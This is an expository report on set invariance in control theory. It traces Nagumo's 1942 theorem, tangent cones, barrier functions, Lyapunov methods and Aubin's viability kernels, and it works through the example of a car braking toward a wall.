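# Set Invariance and Barrier Certificates: From Nagumo's Theorem to Learned Controllers

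## Safety as never leaving a set

In control theory, a set of states is invariant if a system that starts inside it never leaves it. Engineers use invariant sets to prove safety. For example, if a car starts in an invariant set that contains no collision states, it will never collide. The proof covers every starting point in the set and all future time. Simulation cannot do this, because each run follows one starting point for a finite time. A barrier certificate is a function whose values and rate of change provide the proof without anyone having to compute a trajectory.

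Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, trace the mathematics to the 1940s, when the Japanese mathematician Mitio Nagumo found the exact condition under which a set is invariant. Others rediscovered his result around 1970 and, it seems, again in the 2000s. Control engineers later used such sets, which they called positively invariant, to keep systems within their limits, analyse robustness and design controllers. Blanchini (1999) surveyed this work in *Set invariance in control*.

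### States, inputs and trajectories

A car drives straight at a wall. Two numbers describe its situation, the gap d to the wall in metres and the speed v in metres per second. Together they make up the state, the list of numbers x that, with the inputs, determines how the system moves next. The gap alone would not do, since a car standing 10 m from the wall and a car passing the same spot at 30 m/s have very different futures. The car obeys two equations, in which a prime stands for the rate of change over time:

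d′ = −v

v′ = u

The gap shrinks at the speed of the car, and the speed changes at the rate u. This u is the input, the quantity that a driver or a controller chooses. The brakes set a limit to it: u can go no lower than −a, with a = 5 m/s². (The equations describe a car moving forward. Once v reaches zero the car stays where it is.)

An equation of the form x′ = f(x, u) is a differential equation, and solving it from a given starting state gives a trajectory, the state as a function of time. A car that starts 50 m from the wall at 20 m/s and coasts (u = 0) has the trajectory d = 50 − 20t, v = 20. It hits the wall after 2.5 seconds.

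Real cars are also affected by things that nobody chooses, such as a gust of wind or a slope in the road. These are called disturbances, and a model can include them as an extra term w, so that v′ = u + w. The example of the car at the wall has no disturbance.

A controller is a rule u = k(x) that determines the input from the current state. Substituting this rule into the equations eliminates u and gives a closed-loop system, in which the state alone determines the motion. For example, if a driver brakes gently in proportion to speed, with u = −0.2v, the closed-loop system is d′ = −v, v′ = −0.2v. The brakes can provide this deceleration at speeds up to 25 m/s.

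Some systems, such as computer programs and controllers that read their sensors ten times a second, move in steps. A discrete-time map x⁺ = F(x) takes each state to the next, so a trajectory is a sequence of states.

### What invariance means exactly

Ames and colleagues define forward invariance for a closed-loop system x′ = f(x) in which f is locally Lipschitz, meaning that near any state, the values of f at two points differ by at most a constant times the distance between the points. This guarantees that each starting state x₀ has exactly one trajectory, defined on some longest time interval starting at 0. A set C is forward invariant if every trajectory that starts in C stays in C throughout its interval. The system is then safe with respect to C.

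The clause about the interval matters because τ may be finite. The equation x′ = x² with x₀ = 1 has the solution x = 1/(1 − t), which goes to infinity as t approaches 1. The set of all x ≥ 1 is still forward invariant under the definition, even though this trajectory exists only until t = 1. A guarantee for all time therefore also requires a proof that trajectories do not blow up. If an invariant set is bounded and contains its own boundary, and f is locally Lipschitz around it, then every trajectory that starts in the set exists for all future time.

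For the gentle driver, the rate of change of d − 5v is −v − 5(−0.2v) = 0, so d − 5v stays constant along every trajectory. If d is at least 5v at the start, it remains so. The set of states with d ≥ 5v and v between 0 and 25 is therefore forward invariant for this driver. Since 5v is never negative in this set, neither is d, so the car is never inside the wall. At 20 m/s, the driver needs to be at least 100 m from the wall.

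A set C is invariant under a discrete-time map F if and only if F(x) is in C for every x in C. If one step cannot leave the set, then by induction no number of steps can. If there is a disturbance, the condition must hold for every value the disturbance can take. A differential equation has no next step to check, so Nagumo's theorem instead gives a condition on the directions of motion at the boundary of the set.

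A safety proof requires an invariant set that contains every state the system may start from and no forbidden states. Invariance alone proves little, because the set of all states is invariant for any system.

### Permitted states and invariant sets

The designer of the car's controller permits every state with d ≥ 0, but this constraint set is not a safe set, because it includes states from which a collision is unavoidable. For example, a car 1 m from the wall and moving toward it at 20 m/s satisfies the constraint, but it will hit the wall in about a twentieth of a second. Full braking would reduce its speed by only 0.25 m/s in that time. No controller can therefore make the constraint set invariant.

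Ames and colleagues distinguish the allowable set from a safe set inside it, which is often strictly smaller. They give two reasons why a controller may be unable to make the whole allowable set invariant: the available inputs may be too weak, or the input may affect the constraint only indirectly. Both apply to the car. Its brakes are limited, and the equation d′ = −v does not contain u, so at the moment of contact even infinitely strong brakes would act too late.

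In some states a crash is clearly unavoidable, and in others the car can clearly stop. At 20 m/s, for example, the gentle driver can stop if the wall is 100 m away. From 60 m away the gentle driver hits it, but that driver never brakes harder than 4 m/s² at that speed and eases off as the car slows, so someone who braked differently might stop in time. From which states (d, v) can the car still stop?

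### Safety and liveness

The technical sense of "safety" comes from computer science. In *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, Lamport (1977) divided the properties one must prove about a program into safety properties, which state that something will not happen, and liveness properties, which state that something must happen. For instance, it is a safety property that a program never stops with a wrong answer, and a liveness property that it eventually stops.

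In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) formalized the distinction between safety and liveness. An execution that violates a safety property does so at an identifiable point, and nothing that happens later can undo the violation. Any finite execution can still be extended to satisfy a liveness property, since the good event may yet happen. They proved that every property of executions is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

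Lamport's example shows how close a safety proof for a program is to a proof of invariance. One process puts messages into a buffer with room for b of them, while another takes messages out. The claim is that the number n of messages in the buffer always lies between 0 and b. Lamport's method is to check that the initial state is legitimate, and then that any single step from a legitimate state leads to another one. The bare claim 0 ≤ n ≤ b fails the second check. If the buffer is full and the producer has already passed its test for free space, n is within bounds, but the producer's next write raises it to b + 1.

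To prove that the real program never reaches that state, Lamport attached a stronger assertion to each point in each process. Together, these assertions remain true after every step and imply the original claim. Lamport (2024), in *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, uses the current name for such a formula, an inductive invariant. Every step from a state that satisfies the formula must lead to a state that also satisfies it, even if no execution reaches the earlier state. The original claim corresponds to the car's constraint d ≥ 0, the inductive invariant corresponds to an invariant set inside it, and the main task in both cases is to find the smaller set.

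Ames and colleagues apply Lamport's distinction between safety and liveness to control. Their example of safety is invariance, and their example of liveness is asymptotic stability, the property of a resting point to which the system returns after a push. The second example fits only loosely. Sontag (1989), in *A 'universal' construction of Artstein's theorem on nonlinear stabilization*, defines global asymptotic stability as requiring that every trajectory converge to the point and that trajectories starting near the point stay near it. Convergence is a liveness property, but staying near is a safety property because it means that something never happens. Stability therefore includes some safety, as Alpern and Schneider's theorem would lead one to expect, but this safety concerns the area around the resting point and need not have anything to do with walls.

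A car that stays parked is safe with respect to the wall, but it doesn't reach its destination. If it drives through the wall and stops in its parking bay, it has converged to its target without being safe. Engineers want both safety and stability, but Ames and colleagues argue that control theory has given far more attention to stability, for which it has had a powerful tool since the nineteenth century.

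### Lyapunov functions

The Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov published the tool in 1892. It shows that a system settles at a point by finding a function V of the state that is zero at the point, positive everywhere else, and decreasing along every trajectory. This doesn't require solving the differential equation, because the chain rule gives the rate of change of V as V′ = ∇V(x)·f(x), the gradient of V multiplied by the velocity of the state. For a weight on a spring with friction, V can be the energy. With mass and stiffness equal to one, position y and friction coefficient c, the energy is ½(y² + y′²) and its rate of change is −c·y′², which is never positive. The rate is zero for an instant at each turning point, so the proof needs a short extra argument. Ames and colleagues use a stricter condition, V′ ≤ −γ(V), where γ is a strictly increasing function with γ(0) = 0. If γ(V) =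 V, for example, V falls at least as fast as e^(−t) and after three seconds is below 5% of its initial value.

This works for a closed-loop system. If the controller does not exist yet, one can look for a control Lyapunov function instead, a V for which at every state other than the target some input makes V′ negative. For a system x′ = f(x) + g(x)u with a single input, write p for ∇V·f and q for ∇V·g, so that V′ = p + qu. Wherever q is not zero, a suitable u obviously exists. The condition therefore has force only where q = 0 and the input has no grip on V; there p must be negative, so that V falls unaided. Zvi Artstein proved in 1983 that a smooth control Lyapunov function always yields a stabilizing controller, smooth everywhere except perhaps at the target. The proofs showed that a controller exists without showing how to write one down. Sontag supplied a formula:

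u = −(p + √(p² + q⁴)) / q, and u = 0 where q = 0

Substituting the formula gives V′ = −√(p² + q⁴), which is negative away from the target. The unstable system x′ = x + u with V = ½x² has p = x² and q = x, so the formula gives u = −(1 + √2)x and the closed loop is x′ = −√2·x. Finding V is usually the hard part, since the controller then follows by arithmetic.

A Lyapunov function can also prove safety. Since V never increases along a trajectory, a trajectory that starts where V ≤ c stays in that region. The region is therefore forward invariant, and if it lies within the constraint set, the system is safe when it starts there. But this condition is stricter than safety requires. The same argument makes the region V ≤ c′ invariant for every c′ < c, so the controller must also keep the state inside each smaller region it enters, even though safety only requires staying inside the original one.

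A robot in a corridor shows why requiring V to decrease is too restrictive. Let the corridor run from x = −5 to x = 5, let the robot choose its velocity, x′ = u, and take V = x², so that the region V ≤ 25 is the corridor. Since V′ = 2xu, V decreases only when the robot moves towards the middle. A robot at x = 1 can therefore never move out to x = 2, even though that position is safe, and so it cannot patrol the corridor. To stay safe, it only needs to avoid moving outwards at the two ends. Ames and colleagues make the same criticism of an earlier proposal, the barrier Lyapunov function, which is too conservative because it also makes every level set invariant.

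A single set can be described by a function whose sign changes at the set's edge. Control engineers usually call this function h, with h(x) ≥ 0 on the safe side. The literature on barrier certificates uses B, with B(x) ≤ 0 on the safe side, so B corresponds to −h. This report uses both letters with these signs throughout. For the corridor, h = 25 − x² and B = x² − 25. At x = 3, h is 16 and B is −16, and both are zero at the ends. The robot gets closer to leaving the safe set as h falls, or equivalently as B rises. A robot that walks from 1 m to 4 m lowers h from 24 to 9 but stays safe. Its direction matters only at h = 0, and Nagumo's theorem turns that observation into a test for whether the robot can leave the set.

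## Nagumo's theorem: testing invariance at the boundary

Nagumo, who worked at the Imperial University of Osaka, presented his theorem on 16 May 1942 and published it that year in a nine-page paper in German. Menner and Lavretsky (2024) translated the paper into English in *Translation of Nagumo's Foundational Work on Barrier Functions*.

The paper starts from a proof that Oskar Perron published in 1915. Perron studied a single equation x′ = F(t, x) and two curves, one above the other. He showed that if the lower curve never rises faster than F at its own points, and the upper curve never rises more slowly, then from any starting point between them, some solution stays between them. Nagumo replaced the region between the curves with an arbitrary closed set, meaning a set that contains its boundary, in any number of dimensions. His theorems allow the velocity to depend on time and the set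 to move, but they are easier to state for a fixed set C and an equation x′ = f(x).

### Stepping through the set

Theorem 1 assumes that C is closed and f is continuous. It states that from each point of C some solution stays in C for at least a short time if and only if C passes the following test. For every x₀ in C and every ε > 0, there must be a time step s shorter than ε and a point x₁ in C with

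|(x₁ − x₀)/s − f(x₀)| < ε

The fraction is the constant velocity that would carry the state from x₀ to x₁ in time s. So C must contain points arbitrarily close to where the state would be after moving at velocity f(x₀) for a short time.

If a solution x(t) from x₀ stays in C, the test holds because we can take x(s) as x₁, and the average velocity (x(s) − x₀)/s tends to f(x₀) as s shrinks. The converse is harder because it requires constructing a solution using only points of C. Nagumo does this with polygonal paths. He steps from x₀ to a point x₁ in C, from there to x₂ in C, and so on. Each step takes less time than ε, and its velocity is within ε of f at the point where it begins. Straight lines join the points into a path whose corners all lie in C.

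A point moving counterclockwise around the unit circle at speed 1 satisfies x′ = −y and y′ = x. At (1, 0) its velocity is (0, 1). Euler's method follows this velocity for a step of 0.1 and lands at (1, 0.1), outside the circle. Nagumo's path can instead step to (0.995, 0.0998), which is on the circle. The velocity of this step differs from (0, 1) by only 0.05, and halving the step roughly halves the difference. Aubin (1999), in *The Method of Characteristics Revisited*, gives a version of the proof that finds each corner of the path by taking an Euler step and then moving to the nearest point of the set.

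The steps might shrink so quickly that the path never gets past some time. To rule this out, Nagumo lets ξ be the latest time that such paths can approach and supposes that ξ is earlier than the time the path needs to reach. Near x₀ the speed |f| is at most some number M, so the paths move no faster than M + 1 and stay in a bounded region. Their endpoints therefore accumulate at some point x* as their times approach ξ, and x* is in C because C is closed. Applying the test at x* gives another point of C at a time later than ξ. Since f is continuous and the inequality is strict, a path that ends close enough to x* can step straight to this later point and get past ξ, which is a contradiction.

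To finish the proof, Nagumo lets ε = 1/N shrink to zero, which gives a sequence of paths with speeds of at most M + 1. By Ascoli's theorem, a subsequence converges uniformly to a continuous curve. The curve lies in C because the paths' corners lie in C and get closer together as N grows. The velocities along the paths converge to f, so the curve solves the equation.

When C is the whole space, the test always holds because x₁ can be x₀ + s·f(x₀). Theorem 1 then reduces to Peano's theorem that a differential equation with a continuous right-hand side has a solution from every starting point.

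### The tangent cone

Textbooks usually state the theorem with a notion that Georges Bouligand and Francesco Severi introduced independently in the early 1930s. A direction v belongs to the tangent cone of C at x if there are times sₙ shrinking to zero and directions vₙ tending to v such that every point x + sₙvₙ lies in C. Equivalently, the distance from x + sv to C, divided by s, comes arbitrarily close to zero as s shrinks. Theorem 1 then becomes a short condition:

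f(x) is in the tangent cone of C at x, for every x in C

At an interior point the tangent cone contains every direction, so only the boundary needs checking. At a boundary point, the cone also includes a direction that leaves the set if the distance to the set after time s, divided by s, tends to zero as s does. For example, moving from the point (1, 0) on the unit disc in the direction (0, 1) leaves the disc immediately, but the distance to the disc after time s is only about s²/2. Dividing by s gives about s/2, which tends to zero, so the direction is in the cone.

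We can try the test on the gentle driver, who brakes with u = −0.2v. The set with d ≥ 5v and v between 0 and 25 has straight edges. On the edge d = 5v, the velocity of the state is (−v, −0.2v), which is −0.2v times (5, 1) and so points along the edge. On the edge v = 25, the speed is falling, so the state moves inwards, or along d = 5v at the corner. On the edge v = 0, the car is standing still. The set therefore passes the test on its whole boundary, and we didn't need to notice that d − 5v stays constant. The constraint set d ≥ 0 fails the test at d = 0, v = 20, where the velocity (−20, u) points out of the set for every u.

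At a boundary point of a polyhedron, Nagumo's condition involves only the faces that meet at that point. *Positive Invariance Condition for Continuous Dynamical Systems Based on Nagumo Theorem* (2022) derives the tangent cones of polyhedra, ellipsoids and convex cones and uses them to give explicit invariance conditions for these sets.

For less regular sets, mathematicians have proposed several tangent cones. *Navigation in Unknown Environments Using Safety Velocity Cones* (2020) notes that the versions of Bouligand, Clarke and Bony agree on convex sets but can differ on others. For example, a robot may have to stay outside a building that fills the quadrant x > 0, y > 0, with its corner at the origin. At the corner, Bouligand's cone contains the three quarters of all directions that do not lead into the building. Clarke's cone also excludes directions that lead into the building from nearby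 points of the set, so it contains only the quarter with both components at most zero.

For a continuous f, this difference does not affect the outcome. The test requires the velocity's y-component to be at most zero along the wall y = 0, and its x-component to be at most zero along the wall x = 0. By continuity, both requirements also hold at the corner, so the velocity there lies in Clarke's cone under either definition. In a related general result, Aubin proves that for continuous f the test remains equivalent if one replaces Bouligand's cone at every point with the smallest closed convex cone that contains it. At the corner of the building, that larger cone contains every direction, so only the conditions along the walls restrict the velocity.

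The gentle driver's state moves exactly along an edge of the set, so a slight disturbance could push it out. *Nagumo's Theorem for Dubovitskij-Miljutin Tangent Cones* (2025) proves a strict version of the theorem for locally Lipschitz f. This version uses a smaller cone, which contains a direction only if all sufficiently close directions also lead into the set.

### One solution or every solution

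Theorem 1 guarantees that at least one solution stays in the set. Safety requires every solution to stay, and a continuous f can allow several solutions from the same starting point. Nagumo called a set "admissible to the right" if some solution from each point stays in it for a while. He called a set that no solution leaves "majorant to the right", a term he took from Masuo Hukuhara, who had developed Perron's idea. Aubin calls the first property viability and the second invariance.

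The equation x′ = √|x| on the set x ≤ 0 passes the test because the velocity at the boundary point x = 0 is zero, which belongs to every tangent cone. But not every solution stays in the set. One solution starting at 0 stays there forever, while another, x = t²/4, leaves the set immediately. The second solves the equation because its derivative is t/2, which equals √(t²/4) for t ≥ 0. A solution can also stay at 0 for any length of time before leaving. Starting further inside the set does not prevent this, because a solution that starts at −1 reaches 0 at t = 2 and can then stay or leave.

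Theorem 6 gives a condition that excludes such cases. Suppose that C passes the test of Theorem 1 and that there is a constant L such that, for every x outside C and its nearest point x* in C,

|f(x) − f(x*)| ≤ L·|x − x*|

If f is also Lipschitz with constant L, then no solution that starts in C leaves it. Let r be the distance from the state x to C, and let x* be the nearest point in C. By Theorem 1, some solution starting at x* stays in C. The state moves with velocity f(x) and this solution starts with velocity f(x*), so the gap between them widens at a rate of at most Lr. Hence r also grows at a rate of at most Lr, and r·e^(−Lt) never increases. Since r starts at zero, it stays zero. Nagumo's own proof uses a distance that combines time and space, because his set may move.

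For x′ = √|x| and the set x ≤ 0, the condition requires √x ≤ Lx for every x > 0. At x = 0.0001 this means L ≥ 100, and the required L grows without limit as x approaches 0. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. It fails for the same reason on the set x ≥ 0, yet no solution leaves that set, because x never decreases.

The inequality concerns velocities outside C as well as on it. Aubin points out that whether some solution can stay in the set depends only on f within the set, whereas invariance also depends on f outside it. In the example, t²/4 is a solution only because of the values of f at positive x, which the boundary test does not use.

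If f is locally Lipschitz, as Ames and colleagues assume in their definition of forward invariance, then the inequality of Theorem 6 holds near every point of C. Each starting point then has only one solution, so "some solution stays in C" and "every solution stays in C" are equivalent. The tangent cone test is therefore both necessary and sufficient for forward invariance.

### Testing with a function

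Tangent cones can be hard to compute, so it helps to test a function such as h or B instead. Nagumo also did this in Theorem 3, where C is the set on which a function φ is at most zero, so φ serves as B. The function φ must be Lipschitz but need not be differentiable. If φ is strictly decreasing along the motion wherever φ = 0, then every solution that starts in C stays there. To leave C, a solution would have to pass through a last moment with φ = 0, after which φ is positive, which is impossible if φ is decreasing at that moment.

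This argument does not require solutions to be unique. For instance, the right-hand side of x′ = √|x| − 0.01 is no smoother than before, but with φ = x the rate of change at the boundary is −0.01, so no solution leaves the set x ≤ 0. However, the strict inequality excludes motion along the boundary, such as that of the gentle driver.

To allow equality, take a continuously differentiable function h and let C be the set where h ≥ 0. Suppose that the gradient ∇h is not zero at a boundary point x. For a small step s in a direction v,

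h(x + sv) ≈ h(x) + s·∇h(x)·v = s·∇h(x)·v

If ∇h·v is positive, the step leads into C, so v is in the tangent cone. If it is negative, v and all directions close to it lead out, so v is not in the cone. If it is zero, one can tilt v slightly towards ∇h. Every tilted direction leads into C, and v is the limit of such directions, so it is in the cone. The tangent cone is therefore the half-space of directions with ∇h·v ≥ 0. Since ∇h·f is the rate of change h′ along the motion, Nagumo's condition becomes

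h′ ≥ 0 wherever h = 0

If f is locally Lipschitz and h has a regular boundary, meaning that ∇h is nowhere zero where h = 0, this condition is necessary and sufficient for C to be forward invariant. For the robot in the corridor, h′ = −2xu, so the condition is u ≤ 0 at x = 5 and u ≥ 0 at x = −5. For the weight on a spring, h can be 2 minus the energy. The condition holds because friction never adds energy, but h′ is zero at the turning points, so Theorem 3 would not apply.

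The condition on the gradient is easy to overlook, but the test can give the wrong answer without it. Let x′ = 1 and h = −x³, so that C is the set x ≤ 0. Then h′ = −3x², which is zero at the boundary point x = 0. The test h′ ≥ 0 therefore passes, yet a state that starts at 0 follows x = t and leaves C immediately. Nagumo's tangent cone condition gives the right answer, because the cone at 0 contains only directions v ≤ 0 and the velocity is 1. The test on h′ goes wrong because the gradient of h is zero at 0 and so doesn't indicate which direction leads out of C. If we instead describe the same set with h = −x, then h′ = −1 and the test fails, as it should.

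*Characterizing Safety* (Konda, Ames and Coogan, 2019) discusses the mirror image of this example, with h = x³ and x′ = −1. It also points out that some sets, such as single points and closed orbits, can never have a regular boundary because they have zero volume. For example, h = −(x² + y² − 1)² is zero on the unit circle and negative everywhere else, so C is the circle. The gradient of h is zero everywhere on the circle, so the test passes for any dynamics.

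Ames and colleagues acknowledge that an earlier paper on control barrier functions omitted the gradient condition, although its proof relied on Nagumo's theorem and therefore required it. In *On the Converse Safety Problem for Differential Inclusions*, Maghenem and Sanfelice describe one repair for barrier certificates, which is to impose the inequality in a region just outside the set as well. This stronger test correctly rejects h = −x³, since h′ is negative at every x > 0.

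### A function for every invariant set

Nagumo wrote that the main goal of his paper was a necessary and sufficient condition for every solution to stay in a set. He gave one in Theorem 5, which gets far less attention than Theorem 1. It uses a lower integral, his term for a function φ(t, x) that is Lipschitz in x and never increases along any solution. Under mild conditions, no solution leaves a closed set C if and only if, near each point of C, there is a lower integral that is zero on C and positive outside it.

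If such a function exists, the proof takes one line, because φ starts at zero and cannot increase, so it cannot become positive. Surprisingly, the function always exists. Nagumo built it from a function that Hiroshi Okamura had used in 1941 to study when an equation has only one solution. Let P and Q be two points, each consisting of a time and a state, with Q later than P. A trip from P to Q may follow solutions and may also jump to a different state at any moment. Okamura's function D(P, Q) is the greatest lower bound, over all such trips, on the total length of the jumps. It is zero exactly when a solution leads from P to Q.

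Nagumo defines φ at a point as the smallest penalty over paths from C to that point. Following a solution adds no penalty, so φ cannot increase along it. If no solution leaves C, no path out of C has zero penalty, and φ is positive outside C. For x′ = √|x| and the set x ≤ 0, the solution x = t²/4 leaves the set with zero penalty, so φ would be zero at some points outside it.

The construction succeeds in the simple case x′ = x with the set x ≤ 0. Solutions that start outside the set move away from it, so the distance to the set cannot serve as φ. The jump needed to reach a state x > 0 at time t is smallest at time 0, because the motion then has the most time to enlarge it. A jump of size x·e^(−t) at time 0 grows to x by time t, so φ = x·e^(−t) outside the set, and this is constant along every solution there.

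Here φ depends on time, although the equation does not. No continuous function of x alone could replace φ. Such a function would have to be zero at x = 0 and never increase as x moves to the right, so it could not be positive anywhere outside the set. Theorem 5 is also local, and its functions need not be smooth. Later converse theorems address when a single certificate can cover the whole state space and how smooth it can be.

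### Comparison with a scalar equation

Theorem 7 reduces a question about many variables to a question about one. Let S be a function of the state, and suppose that its rate of change along the motion satisfies S′ ≤ F(S) for some continuous function F. Now consider the scalar equation s′ = F(s). If no solution of this equation can rise from below a level ω to above it, then no solution of the original system can carry S above ω. The level may vary with time, and so may F and S. (The translation has a sign slip in the proof: the auxiliary function φ should be positive above ω, as in the German original.)

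This can show that trajectories do not blow up in finite time. Suppose that |f(x)| ≤ c(|x| + 1) for some constant c, and take S = |x|. The distance from the origin cannot grow faster than the speed, so S′ ≤ c(S + 1). The solution of s′ = c(s + 1) from s₀ is (s₀ + 1)e^(ct) − 1, and therefore

|x(t)| ≤ (|x₀| + 1)e^(ct) − 1

With c = 0.1 and |x₀| = 1, the state is at most about 4.4 from the origin after ten seconds. The bound is finite at every time, so the solution continues forever. Aubin derives the same bound for solutions that stay in a set. The argument does not apply to the earlier example x′ = x², because x² outgrows every linear bound.

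The comparison also explains what went wrong with h = −x³. Let S = −h = x³. Along x′ = 1, the rate of change of S is 3x² = 3S^(2/3). The scalar equation s′ = 3s^(2/3) has the solution s = 0, but s = t³ also starts at 0 and rises above it, so Theorem 7 gives no guarantee. Uniqueness fails here as it does for x′ = √|x|, but the cause is the flatness of h at 0, since the original equation x′ = 1 has a unique solution from every starting point.

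Konda and colleagues base their theory on this kind of comparison. They require h′ ≥ −μ(h) throughout the domain, where μ is chosen so that no solution of w′ = −μ(w) starting at 0 becomes negative, and conclude that the set h ≥ 0 is invariant. Apart from technical conditions, this result is Theorem 7 with S = −h and ω = 0, although they present it as an alternative to Nagumo's classical argument. They add an exact description of which functions μ are suitable.

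### Bony, Brezis and later versions

According to Aubin, mathematicians apparently forgot Nagumo's theorem and rediscovered it many times over the following twenty years. The versions by Jean-Michel Bony (1969) and Haïm Brezis (1970) became standard, and they describe the boundary differently.

Bony, who was studying partial differential equations, used normal vectors instead of tangent directions. A nonzero vector n is an outer normal to C at x if the closed ball with centre x + n and radius |n| meets C only at x. For locally Lipschitz f, C is forward invariant if and only if n·f(x) ≤ 0 for every outer normal at every point. On a smooth boundary, this means that the velocity has no outward component. The corner of the robot's building has no outer normal, because any ball that touches the corner from inside the building also crosses one of the walls. Bony's condition therefore holds trivially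 at the corner, and invariance again depends on the velocities along the walls.

Brezis's condition requires that, for every x in C, the distance from x + s·f(x) to C, divided by s, tends to zero as s shrinks to zero. A common proof that this suffices tracks the squared distance from a trajectory to C and shows that it grows at a rate at most proportional to its current value, much as in Nagumo's proof of Theorem 6.

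*Characterizing Positively Invariant Sets* (2020) describes computer scientists' progress on algorithms that decide whether a given set is invariant under a differential equation. Ghanbarpour and Sanfelice, in *A Duality Approach to Set Invariance and Safety for Nonlinear Systems*, list versions of Nagumo's theorem for systems with jumps and for differential inclusions, in which the velocity may be any member of a set F(x). For the car at the wall, F(x) can contain every velocity (−v, u) that the brakes and engine allow.

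## Sets that a controller can keep the state inside

A set is controlled invariant if a controller can choose inputs that keep the state inside it forever. *Optimal Safety for Constrained Differential Inclusions using Nonsmooth Control Barrier Functions* (Ghanbarpour, Isaly and colleagues, 2022) defines this as the existence of a feedback rule k that picks a permitted input k(x) at each state x and makes the set forward invariant for the closed-loop system.

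The French mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin defines these sets by their trajectories. Let U(x) be the set of permitted inputs at x, and let F(x) be the set of velocities f(x, u) that these inputs produce. A set K is viable if, from every state in K, at least one solution of x′ ∈ F(x) stays in K for all time. In a system without inputs, safety would require every solution to stay in K, but here one is enough because the controller chooses which solution the system follows. According to *Viability Kernels of Differential Inclusions with Constraints*, control theorists use "controlled invariant" for the sets that viability theorists call viability domains.

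A union of controlled invariant sets is also controlled invariant, since the controller can apply the inputs that work for whichever set contains the state. Every constraint set therefore has a largest controlled invariant subset, called its viability kernel. The kernel consists of exactly the states from which a controller can keep the state in the constraint set forever.

### The viability theorem

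Aubin (1991), in *Viability Theorems for Differential Inclusions*, extends Nagumo's theorem to systems with a choice of velocities. Under the assumptions below, a closed set K is viable if and only if

F(x) contains a direction in the tangent cone of K at x, for every x in K

Aubin and Frankowska (1992), in *Set-Valued Analysis, Viability Theory and Partial Differential Inclusions*, state four assumptions for control systems:

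- The permitted pairs (x, u) form a closed set.
- The function f is continuous.
- The velocity set F(x) is convex at every x, so it contains the whole segment between any two of its members.
- Both f and U grow at most linearly with x, which prevents trajectories from blowing up in finite time.

Aubin considers convexity the only truly restrictive assumption, and he gives an example without it. A state x between −1 and 1 must always move at speed 1, going left when x is positive, right when x is negative, and either way when x = 0. The interval passes the test because the velocities at its ends point inwards. Yet no solution starts at 0, since a state that left 0 to the right would immediately have to move left.

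Aubin's proof follows Nagumo's and builds paths from short steps that return to K. In the example, these paths alternate between steps right and left, and they converge to the constant path x = 0 as the steps shrink. This limit is not a solution, because its velocity is 0, the average of 1 and −1, and F(0) does not contain 0. If F(0) were the whole interval from −1 to 1, the constant path would be a solution. Similarly, rapidly switching a heater that can only be off or on can approximate half power, but no setting delivers it. This problem does not arise for the car, because its velocities (−v, u) form a segment as u varies between full braking and full acceleration.

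Aubin and Frankowska write R(x) for the set of inputs that pass the test at x, and call R the regulation map. Any input that keeps the state in K must belong to R(x) at almost every moment. If several inequalities define K and their gradients meet mild conditions, only the inequalities that hold with equality at x restrict the input there, as in the formula Maderner (1991) uses. If no input passes the test at some state in K, then K is not viable, but it still has a viability kernel, which is closed and may be empty.

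For a system without inputs, Aubin shows in *The Method of Characteristics Revisited* that if a bounded, closed set has an empty kernel, there is a longest time that any trajectory can spend in it. For example, a car without brakes that rolls towards the wall at a constant 10 m/s can stay between 0 and 100 m from it for at most 10 seconds.

### The stopping set of the car

The earlier question about the car can now be answered. Its constraint set is d ≥ 0 and v ≥ 0, where the second inequality means that the car only drives forwards. The kernel is the set of states with

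d ≥ v²/(2a)

Suppose the car is moving at speed v and can slow by at most a each second. It then takes at least v/a seconds to stop and covers at least v²/(2a) metres in that time, so a crash is unavoidable if it has less room than that.

With at least this much room, the car can stop, and the viability theorem confirms it. Let h = d − v²/(2a). Its rate of change is

h′ = −v − (v/a)·u = −v(1 + u/a)

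On the boundary h = 0 with v > 0, the condition h′ ≥ 0 requires u ≤ −a, which the brakes can meet only at their limit, u = −a. On the edge v = 0, the input u = 0 keeps the car stopped. Every boundary state therefore has an available input that satisfies the invariance condition.

At 20 m/s and a = 5 m/s², the car needs 40 m to stop. The gentle driver needed 100 m, so a driver 60 m from the wall can still stop by braking harder. From 39 m, the car hits the wall at about 3 m/s even under full braking.

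Every permitted input passes the test in the kernel's interior, but only full braking passes on its curved boundary. A driver could apply any permitted input until the state reaches that boundary, then brake fully. A smoother rule is u = −v²/(2d), which brakes at the constant rate that stops the car exactly at the wall. For a car 60 m from the wall at 20 m/s, this rate is 3.3 m/s². The rate never exceeds a if the car starts in the kernel.

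The capture basin adds a target to the constraint. Aubin and Lesne, in *Constructing and exploring wells of energy landscapes*, define it as the set of states from which some solution reaches the target in finite time without first leaving the constraint set. Suppose the car can coast and brake but not accelerate, and its target is to stop within 1 m of the wall. A moving car in the kernel can coast to the kernel's boundary and then brake fully, so it belongs to the capture basin. A car parked 10 m away is outside the basin because it cannot start moving.

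### Inputs that cannot jump

The driver who brakes only at the boundary must go from coasting to full braking instantly, which real brakes cannot do. Aubin and Frankowska reached the same problem mathematically. A feedback rule must pick one input from R(x) at each state, and when inequalities define K, R(x) changes abruptly at the boundary. They therefore limit how fast the input can change and treat the input as part of the state. The kernel then consists of pairs (x, u) and excludes those from which the input cannot change in time to keep x in K.

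Suppose the brakes take half a second to build up to 5 m/s². A car coasting at 20 m/s covers 9.8 m in that half second and slows to 18.75 m/s. It then needs another 35.2 m to stop, for a total of about 45 m. A car 42 m from the wall is therefore in the first model's kernel but not the second's. A viability kernel is exact for the model, so any error in the model carries over to the kernel.

Aubin and Frankowska illustrate the method with a price that restrains consumption of a scarce good. With all constants equal to one, consumption follows x′ = x − u and must stay between 0 and 1, while the price u can change by at most 1 per unit of time. If the price could jump, setting u = x would hold consumption at any permitted level. But if the price starts at zero and has to rise gradually, consumption that starts above 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63, will exceed 1 before the price is high enough to stop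 it growing.

Heavy solutions keep the input constant whenever viability allows and otherwise change it as slowly as possible. A driver following a heavy solution coasts until about 45 m from the wall, then starts to brake.

### Deleting states step by step

For a system that moves in steps, one can look for the kernel by starting with the constraint set and repeatedly deleting states that the controller cannot keep inside. *On the Minimax Reachability of Target Sets and Target Tubes* (Bertsekas and Rhodes, 1971) developed this method for a finite number of steps and for disturbances known only to lie in a bounded set. It treats the problem as a game in which, at each step, the controller sees the state and chooses u, and then an opponent who knows u chooses the disturbance w. The controller must keep the state inside the set for every disturbance the opponent can choose.

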